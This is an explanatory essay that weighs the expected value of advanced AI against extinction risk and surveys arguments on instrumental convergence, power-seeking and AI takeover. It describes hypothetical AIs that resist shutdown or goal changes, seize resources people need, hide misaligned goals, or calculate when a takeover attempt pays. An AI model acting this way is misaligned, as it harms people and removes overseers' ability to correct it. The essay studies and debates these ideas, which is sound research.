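# Could advanced AI have a net expected payoff near zero? Resource-seeking AI, catastrophe and expected value

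## What does it mean to say advanced AI may be worth nothing on balance?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task as well as a person. The companies trying to build it hope for faster economic growth, cures for disease and far less drudgery. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some of them fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Anyone who takes both the hope and the fear seriously has to weigh them together. If the expected benefits and harms are about equal, advanced AI has an expected payoff near zero, despite the good it might do.

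The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of $50, although no single toss pays $50. Value can also be counted in lives. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, about a thousandth of everyone alive. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, weighs longer lives, more leisure and unprecedented growth against the risk to human existence. He thinks the costs and benefits run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, but he does not subtract the costs from the benefits.

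### The argument in six premises

The conclusion that the two sides cancel has no standard statement. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists made the parts separately, and most of them drew other conclusions. Assembled, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build an AI capable enough to take control of the resources on which they depend, even if they resist.
2. The AI's goals will differ from ours, and it will give human life little weight beside them.
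3. In pursuing those goals it will take energy, land and matter that people need.
4. As a result people will die, or will live on without control over their future.
5. If people build advanced AI, all of this will happen with some probability *p* that is too large to ignore.
6. The loss, if it happens, is at least comparable in size to the benefit that people would enjoy if it does not.

Therefore the expected loss offsets much or all of the expected benefit.

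The first four premises describe what an AI would do, and the last two concern how to weigh that behavior. A reader can accept either group and reject the other.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Olle Häggström, 2025) carefully sets out the opening steps. Häggström claims that a machine vastly better than humans at the thinking needed to take over the world is possible, that people could build one in the not-too-distant future, and that it may put quite different goals ahead of human welfare unless its makers align its goals closely with human values. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. Häggström considers it nearly obvious that such a machine is possible, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence, but he considers the timing much more open to debate.

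*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two well-known sources for the premise about resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that human bodies consist of useful matter and that people need many more local resources to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, said more bluntly that the AI neither hates nor loves you, and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else." Both remarks rest on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources.

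In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) first model a benevolent AI that steers the economy to maximise the value of human consumption over time. They then replace human consumption in the AI's objective with another good, such as paperclips, and change nothing else. The AI now diverts all energy and materials to that good, leaving nothing to keep people alive, so in the model the probability of human survival drops to zero at the moment the AI takes over. This result does not depend on the AI being hostile or conscious. However, the model assumes that the AI places no value at all on people, and a small positive value might change the result.

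People also differ on what counts as the bad outcome. An AI takeover means AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment means humanity permanently loses control of its future, which need not involve extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people in the industry use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability of catastrophe, but some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore have losses of very different sizes in mind.

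### The break-even calculation

A payoff is always a payoff compared with something. The baseline is the alternative with which one compares building advanced AI, such as never building it or building it later. Call the value of the baseline *V*. If things go well, the world is worth *V* + *B*, where *B* is the benefit. If catastrophe strikes, the world is worth *V* − *L*, where *L* is the loss. The expected value of building is then

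(1 − *p*)(*V* + *B*) + *p*(*V* − *L*) = *V* + (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the net expected payoff:

net expected payoff = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

The two-outcome formula stays exact even if AI could go moderately well or moderately badly, as long as *B* is the average benefit across all outcomes without a catastrophe and *L* is the average loss across all outcomes with one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains the corresponding identity for the loss side, in which expected loss equals the probability of the event times the average loss given the event. Someone still has to supply *L* because, as the paper warns, the identity doesn't give humanity's future an agreed value.

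The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which the payoff is exactly zero. Setting (1 − *p*)*B* equal to *pL* and solving for *p* gives

break-even probability = *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the loss *L* is as large as the benefit, the break-even probability is 50%, and building AI has a positive expected payoff at any lower risk. If the benefit is *L*/9, the break-even probability falls to (1/9)/(10/9), or 10%. At that risk, the 90% chance of gaining *L*/9 adds 0.1*L* to the expected payoff, and the 10% chance of losing *L* subtracts the same amount.

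Häggström's opening example shows how easily ordinary intuitions lead to a large *L*. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. At that risk, the jump breaks even if the loss is 99 times the benefit. A passenger who refuses on grounds of expected value therefore only has to think that the lives in the car are worth more than a little over eight hours of saved time (99 times five minutes).

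The table gives the net expected payoff for several combinations, in multiples of *B*. In its top row, a catastrophe is no worse than the baseline, and the only harm is missing out on the benefit.

| Size of loss | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 99% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 100% |
| *L* = *B* | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.98 | 50% |
| *L* = 9*B* | 0.90 | 0 | −4 | −8.9 | 10% |
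| *L* = 99*B* | 0 | −9 | −49 | −98 | 1% |

People who say that the risk "cancels the benefit" sometimes consider only the top row. They multiply the benefit by the chance of living to enjoy it, which gives (1 − *p*)*B*. This is near zero only if catastrophe is nearly certain, since a 10% risk leaves 90% of the benefit and even a 50% risk leaves half. Otherwise, the near-zero conclusion also depends on the loss term. A loss "comparable" to the benefit, as in the sixth premise, is not enough, because with equal stakes and a 10% risk the payoff is still 80% of *B*. The payoff is near zero only when *p* is close to *B*/(*B* + *L*).

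The expected payoff is near zero only for a narrow range of probabilities. If "near zero" means within a tenth of the benefit *B* either way, and the loss equals the benefit, then the probability of catastrophe *p* must be between 45% and 55%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, *p* must be between 9% and 11%, and if it is 99 times the benefit, between 0.9% and 1.1%. The larger the loss, the less likely it is that the two sides balance.

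Break-even reasoning can settle a question without an exact estimate of the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies it to science as a whole, with biological catastrophes as the danger. It finds that the net value of science falls to zero when such catastrophes kill about 0.16% of humanity a year, equivalent to one that kills half of humanity every 320 years. This threshold is about 77 times the median estimate of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and about four times that of experts in the field. Either group could have underestimated the risk by a fair margin and the net value of science would still be positive. For AI, however, estimates of *p* vary so widely that many break-even values fall within their range.

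In the formula, *p* has to be the probability of catastrophe given that people build advanced AI, whereas many published figures also factor in the chance that nobody manages to build it. Growiec and Prettner's decomposition shows the difference. In their scheme, doom occurs if transformative AI (roughly AGI with wide economic use) arrives, takes over the important decisions, and either is misaligned from the start or goes astray later and cannot be corrected. If each of these four uncertain steps has a 50% probability, the probability of doom is about 19%. If arrival is certain, it doubles to 37.5%, which is the figure to use in the formula. Another of their illustrations also gives about 20%, but it already takes arrival as certain and gives takeover a probability of only 30%, so its result can be used without adjustment.

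*p* also has to cover the whole undertaking. Häggström warns against accepting a 2% risk for one new model and then again for each of its successors and competitors. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

*B* and *p* are also not independent. In Growiec and Prettner's scheme, AI speeds up growth in an economy where humans keep making the important decisions, but growth never becomes explosive because human judgement is slow. The greatest abundance comes only after an AI takeover, a term they use broadly to include people willingly handing over decisions. If they are right, a policy that prevents takeover lowers both the risk and the benefit, so the formula cannot combine the utopian *B* with the *p* of a cautious world.

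### What "near zero" can mean

The most literal meaning is that gains and losses cancel. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, came close to this in 2023. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it will play a central role in saving humanity. If saving humanity is as good as extinction is bad, these two possibilities roughly cancel. Aaronson still favours going ahead, "with extreme caution", which is consistent because some 96% of the probability remains for other outcomes, and he finds it entirely plausible that AI will turn out to be a set of useful tools.

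Aaronson also describes his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%. For someone who goes by expected value alone, a Faust parameter of 2% is the break-even probability, which implies that the loss from catastrophe is 49 times the benefit. Aaronson distinguishes the risk he would accept from the risk he thinks exists.

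Elon Musk has made the same kind of comparison. According to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20% and added that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative one. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, reports the same range from a later interview with *The Economist*. Under the formula, Musk's conclusion requires the benefit to be more than a ninth of the loss at 10%, and more than a quarter of it at 20%. Many people would find that a high value to place on abundance when the possible loss is everyone's life. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a critic's summary of the usual argument for delay, describes the opposite weighting, in which the loss includes all future generations and delayed medical progress for people alive today is negligible by comparison. *L* is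 then so much larger than *B* that even a small risk puts the payoff far below zero.

"Worth nothing" can also mean that the benefit is almost sure not to arrive. This is the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will result in an unprecedented catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to stating the near-zero conclusion outright in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, where they warn that if people rush to reap the benefits, "we get nothing, and worse than nothing." "Worse than nothing" is the accurate description, because when *p* is close to 1 the benefit term vanishes while the loss term is at its largest, so the net payoff is close to −*L*.

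Yudkowsky and Soares compare rushing ahead with taking the time to do the job properly, not with never building superintelligence, which they would consider a great tragedy. Bostrom, answering them in a 2026 paper, says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since people die anyway. The same AI can therefore have a strongly negative payoff compared with a careful later start and a positive one compared with never starting.

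Finally, someone may say "about zero" and mean that the estimate is too uncertain to have a sign. Häggström holds that no reliable probabilities of catastrophe exist for the release of new AI models, and Growiec and Prettner decline to predict *p*. If the loss is nine times the benefit, a person who can say only that *p* lies somewhere between 1% and 50% gets a payoff anywhere from +0.9*B* to −4*B*. That range includes zero but is not an estimate of zero, so it would be a mistake to treat the choice as unimportant. Because the formula is linear in *p*, anyone who can put even rough weights on the possible values of *p* can use their weighted average and get a definite answer, provided *B* and *L* are fixed. The sign is undetermined only for someone who cannot give such weights or cannot say how large the loss is relative to the benefit. Growiec and Prettner avoid this difficulty by asking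 instead how high a *p* a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for the growth that AI might bring.

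## Why would a capable AI take resources that people need?

The third premise of the argument, that a misaligned AI would take energy, land and matter that people need, rests on instrumental convergence. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal. If resources help with nearly every final goal, we could predict that an AI would gather them without knowing its final goal.

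### From a final goal to people's resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises his claim that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, preserve their current goals and amass resources, even if their goals seemed harmless. The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces to a 2003 paper. An AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips will protect itself and resist having its goal changed, because it expects fewer paperclips if either effort fails. It will also gather metal, energy and computers, because they help it make more paperclips.

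Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) lists Bostrom's five: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, so a superintelligence could care only about paperclips. The argument needs both theses. If intelligence guaranteed good goals, a superintelligence that gathered resources would use them well. And nobody could predict that one with strange goals would gather resources at all unless different goals had some means in common.

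Yudkowsky's remark that the AI can use our atoms for something else summarizes the last part of the argument. Bostrom explains it with an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. As Gallow quotes him, such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats, and human beings might be threats and certainly are resources. Heylighen (2026), a critic, writes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies on the same thesis. In Heylighen's account of the scenario, gaining power and resources and removing obstacles help with any goal. Human goals are unlikely to match the AI's, so people become obstacles, and by then the AI has the power to remove them.

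Written out in full, the route from a goal to people's resources has five steps:

1. The AI has a final goal, and it chooses the actions it expects to further that goal most.
2. With more energy, matter and computing power, it could achieve more of the goal or make success more certain.
3. Some of these resources are ones that people occupy or depend on.
4. The AI is able to take them, and taking them costs it less than it gains.
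5. Its goal does not give people enough weight to outweigh the gain.

Therefore the AI takes the resources, and people lose them.

Instrumental convergence covers only the second step. The fourth and fifth are assumptions about the AI's abilities and values, and critics mostly attack the fifth. The third step is hard to deny. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter holds an average of about a hundred million joules per square metre, roughly ten days' sunlight. They add that richer supplies elsewhere in the solar system would not alone protect the Earth, because an AI could take both.

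### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also put the argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and at each time step an agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. An action can use up resources, produce them or both, and some actions require particular resources. The agent's utility, a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies its goals, is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions. The agent always follows the best strategy available. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

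Suppose an AI agent is indifferent to what happens in a region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and eventually returns any it used, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. They prove that if a cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This result is weak because another optimal strategy might leave the region alone. But they also prove that if the extracted resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

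Growiec and Prettner's model left open whether an AI that placed a small positive value on people would spare them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer this for their own model in their third theorem. Suppose events in the region where people live can change the agent's utility by at most Δ. The agent still extracts resources there whenever doing so raises its utility elsewhere by more than Δ.

A small example using the rules of the "Bit Universe" shows how this works. Each region is a row of bits, and every bit is 0, 1 or burnt out. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent tries to maximise the number of 1s, giving some regions more weight than others. In this example, its favourite region contains two 0s and the people's region contains two 1s. Each 1 is worth 1 to the agent in its favourite region and *w* in the people's region.

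If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to flip the other, for a total of 1 + 2*w*. If it burns both of the people's bits, it can flip both of its own, for a total of 2. It therefore burns the people's bits whenever *w* is less than 1/2, so even an agent that valued each of them 40% as much as its own would destroy both.

It is also not enough for the agent to care a great deal about the region. In the Bit Universe, whatever weights the agent has, it leaves at most one 0 in the people's region and turns the other bits into 1s or burns them. People who wanted some of those 0s lose them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care about what people value, not just about the place where they live.

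The theorems assume that the agent can extract the resources and gains by doing so. They also assume that it is a perfect maximiser and that it is outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a perfect maximiser tantamount to an omniscient one, but they expect an approximate maximiser to strip the same regions if it could work out how. That is plausible, but they do not prove it. They also accept that an AI would trade with people as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

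### Counting the options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the agent's goal as given. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what different goals have in common. They use the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that lets the agent collect as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. A state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

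In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to state A, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a junction, where the agent can choose state B or state C and stay there. Only the final state matters. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best state is therefore behind the right door two times in three, which makes that door the more likely choice. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the left door offers an average reward of 1/2, while the better of B and C averages 2/3, so the right door also gives the agent more power.

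The same proportion appears without any random draw. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and the 3 is behind the right door in four of them. Turner and colleagues count "most" reward functions this way. Whenever the smaller branch is better, swapping the rewards between matching states makes the larger branch better. So across all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, the larger branch is better at least as often as the smaller one.

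"At least as often" is a modest standard. *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, uses a much higher one and counts a strategy as convergent if the best available policies for at least 90% of utility functions include it. With one state behind the left door and *n* behind the right, the right door is best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so reaching 90% would take nine states behind the right door.

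Programmers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, like the room behind the left door. Turner and colleagues show that agents maximising their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts enters a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score. This tendency depends on the agent giving weight to future rewards. With independent rewards, an agent that considered only its next step would be equally likely to choose either door.

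The option that gives an agent less power is sometimes the better one. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two-thirds of goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal policies for sufficiently patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but it states that its theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real training rarely produces an optimal policy. The later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to any decision-making process that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function in training.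 It predicts that trained systems tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward their developers trained them on.

### Three claims about power

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of the subject run together three claims of very different strength. Applied to power, they are:

- **Goal Realization:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
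- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people pursue some money or power, but few would seriously harm others for it, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

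The extinction argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The usual informal case for it is that developers will build misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with the wrong goals, and that these AIs will disempower people. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a category. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. The argument requires an AI that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs humanity's loss.

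Those who expect such an AI point to two ways training goes wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as in Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. An AI may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. Researchers trained a simple game-playing agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that both things happen but denies that anyone has shown that they grow into errors large enough to cause catastrophe, because the examples depend on very simple systems or on crude, hand-written goals. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

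That exchange is weak evidence about a future superintelligence. The model stated the right reasons, but an AI that understood human morality without sharing it could give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes that an AI with misaligned goals may have an incentive to hide them. The key-collecting agent, which points the other way, is also weak evidence because nobody had taught it anything about what people value.

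Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. First, he thinks the theorem addresses the wrong stage of the argument. If an AI were already pursuing something disastrous, a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people could not switch it off, but not why it was pursuing something disastrous in the first place. An AI could also seek power, meaning a greater ability to achieve its goals, in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

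Next, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. By the same theorem, if Dreamland is large enough, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If five dream states replace state A in the two-door example, and all rewards are still drawn independently, the best state lies in Dreamland five times in seven. If real AIs would behave this way, developers have an easy fix. If they would not, because a sophisticated AI would see that the dream states are nearly the same, then counting states does not predict how it would respond to shutdown either.

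Finally, Thorstad argues that we can learn little from shuffled rewards about the agent that training produces. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping his values for the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

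This is a good reason not to treat the two-in-three figure as a forecast. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad's objection assumes that training will instil roughly the right values in a superintelligence, which many people who expect catastrophe doubt. He concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so it could still be true.

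### What follows if nobody knows the AI's goals

Tarsney and Gallow ask how an agent that maximises expected utility would behave if its goals were random, leaving aside how training shapes goals. Tarsney adds three conditions: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is, no kind of utility function has zero probability in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

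Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another position offers, plus something more. If the better position always lets the agent shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever its preferences, the agent will almost surely choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. General-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might give an agent this flexibility, although he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". In practice, gaining one option often means giving up another.

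When each of two positions offers something the other lacks, comparing their power may not predict which one an agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. His proof uses a case like this one, with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that thinks one outcome is terrible (utility 0) and the other nine are perfect (utility 1) will rule out the terrible one, for an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that thinks one outcome is perfect and the others are worthless will raise the probability of the perfect one, for an expected utility of 1/4 rather than 1/9. Predicting which option is more likely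 to be chosen therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No expected-utility maximiser prefers any other position to it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether an AI would try to get it still depends on the risks and the alternatives. For example, an AI might assign a utility of 0 to a failed takeover, its worst outcome, and 1 to a successful one, its best. If it expects 0.9 from leaving people in charge, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects only 0.2, any chance above 20% is enough. Tarsney's result is therefore most informative about AIs that have a good chance of taking over, which are the ones the extinction argument concerns, and much less informative about an AI with many strong rivals.

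An AI can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they would all defer to anyone who asked for something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way.

Gallow is more sceptical. He asks whether an agent with random desires is more likely to choose certain acts than one that picks acts at random, and he finds three biases. Such an agent tends to leave less to chance, to keep its current desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop, because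 that would delay the milk. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also responds to the claim that gathering resources would cost a superintelligence very little. A cost is something the agent does not want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to be wary of such assumptions.

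In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) respond that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas they expect dangerous behaviour to involve a series of decisions. An AI might gather resources now to use later, and a model of a single choice cannot represent that plan. They do not think Gallow's brief discussion of sequences contradicts instrumental convergence.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than it may seem. Tarsney shows that agents with random goals tend to prefer a more powerful position when they can have it without giving anything up, and Gallow shows that this does not settle whether they will make sacrifices to get it. Neither claims that real AIs will have random goals. If training reliably gives AIs an aversion to harming people, these results do not apply to them. Otherwise, even a modest tendency to seek power matters, and Tarsney remarks that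 a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

### Single goals, many values and persistence

Heylighen rejects the theorems' assumption that one overriding goal determines everything else about an intelligent agent. He says stories about instrumental convergence treat the agent as this kind of "unitary optimizer". Evolution instead gave animals and people many partly conflicting values, and which of them matters most depends on the situation. When one value favours an extreme action, the others counteract it. Heylighen argues that language models learn a similar mixture of values from human writing, along with their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He thinks there is no chance that such a model would propose making paperclips from human flesh.

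He also argues that a strict maximiser could not work in the real world because it would have to consider too many possibilities. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites, power cuts and countless combinations of them.

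The chess example also shows the limits of this objection. Stockfish, a leading chess program, does not examine every sequence, yet it plays far better than any human. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky notes that Stockfish defends every pawn without anything like human passion, because its general search for winning positions also finds ways to keep its pawns. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a closed world and that its shortcuts do not carry over to open-ended problems. But an AI does not need a perfect plan to notice that more energy or computers would help.

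Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to the suggestion that an advanced AI might follow many competing rules of thumb instead of maximising anything. They expect any AI that deserves to be called AGI to be able to plan, and a planner would see the value of power. Even an AI that didn't plan might seek power if training happened to select rules of thumb that included doing so. They add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, although people are not single-minded maximisers. Thorstad thinks that most people find world domination unappealing, but neither side offers data.

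Yudkowsky argues that having many values could make the problem worse. If an AI's goals had a hundred parts, at least one would probably always benefit from a little more energy, and he thinks that would be enough to make the AI want to capture all of the Sun's output. Heylighen would expect the other ninety-nine to restrain it. Whether they would protect people depends on what those parts are. A preference for tidy spreadsheets, for example, would not. In terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, the question is whether the AI's values, taken together, place more value on people than on what the AI would gain by taking their resources.

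An AI that gathers a moderate amount of resources might also gain nothing by gathering far more. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his argument, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and extreme accumulation does not generally promote goals better than moderate accumulation does. They reply that it would for open-ended goals such as "maximise pleasure", which has no limit in space or time, unlike "have fun tonight", which needs only so many resources. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. They also think an AI with a more direct route to its goal could still gather power as well, much as people who know that water matters most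 for survival still look after their health in other ways.

Another reason to expect AIs not to stop at moderate amounts of resources, according to Yudkowsky, is that companies train them on hard problems. When developers reward reasoning that leads to correct answers, they also reward habits such as checking for errors, backing up and trying another way. An AI with those habits keeps going when it meets an obstacle, even one its developers never meant it to get around. Yudkowsky cites an OpenAI model's conduct in a computer-security test as an early example. Companies promise AI that will cure cancer and ageing, and he doubts that an easygoing AI could do either. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another.

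Persistence supports Goal Pursuit better than it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An AI could work persistently on a cure for cancer but stop once it had found one, or refuse to harm anyone in the process. The chess engine Stockfish plays persistently to win, but it doesn't try to acquire more computers. Yudkowsky's argument for catastrophe also requires an AI with an open-ended goal that gives people too little weight.

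His argument does not require every AI to be like this, however. Some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but that, he writes, "doesn't prevent Elon Musk from existing." Even an AI that was content with little might build a less restrained successor, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted. The risk also accumulates as more AIs are built, as in Häggström's warning about successive releases. If each of 20 superintelligences independently had a 5% chance of being unrestrained, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was. In reality the chances would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods, so the AIs might well be all restrained or all unrestrained.

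One unrestrained AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe only if nothing could stop it. The other 19 would have their own goals, many of which would be harder to achieve if a rival took all the energy and matter. That gives them a reason to resist the rival, though not necessarily to protect people.

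## Would an AI spare people because it costs little or because trade pays?

A superintelligence that could take people's resources might still leave them alone. People need only a tiny part of what it could get elsewhere, so it might give up almost nothing by sparing them. People might also produce something useful to it, and then it could gain more by trading with them than by removing them.

### The price of leaving people alive

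The matter in human bodies is the smallest part of what an AI would give up by sparing people. Eight billion people weighing 70 kilograms each have a total mass of about 5.6 × 10¹¹ kilograms. That is about one part in five quadrillion of the mass of the Solar System's planets, which is about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms, most of it in Jupiter. An AI could use our atoms for something else, as Yudkowsky remarked, but the atoms alone would gain it almost nothing.

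People also need somewhere to live. Earth makes up about 0.2% of the planets' total mass, so an AI that left it alone would give up ten trillion times as much matter as our bodies contain. The AI could use most of that matter if it moved people into artificial habitats. At 70 tonnes per person, habitats for everyone would take only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the planets' mass.

The share of energy is similarly small. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, whose area is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere's. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would therefore lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its power by leaving a gap for Earth. Human bodies need far less than that. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*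 that a person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming takes much more, because crops store only a percent or so of the light that hits them.

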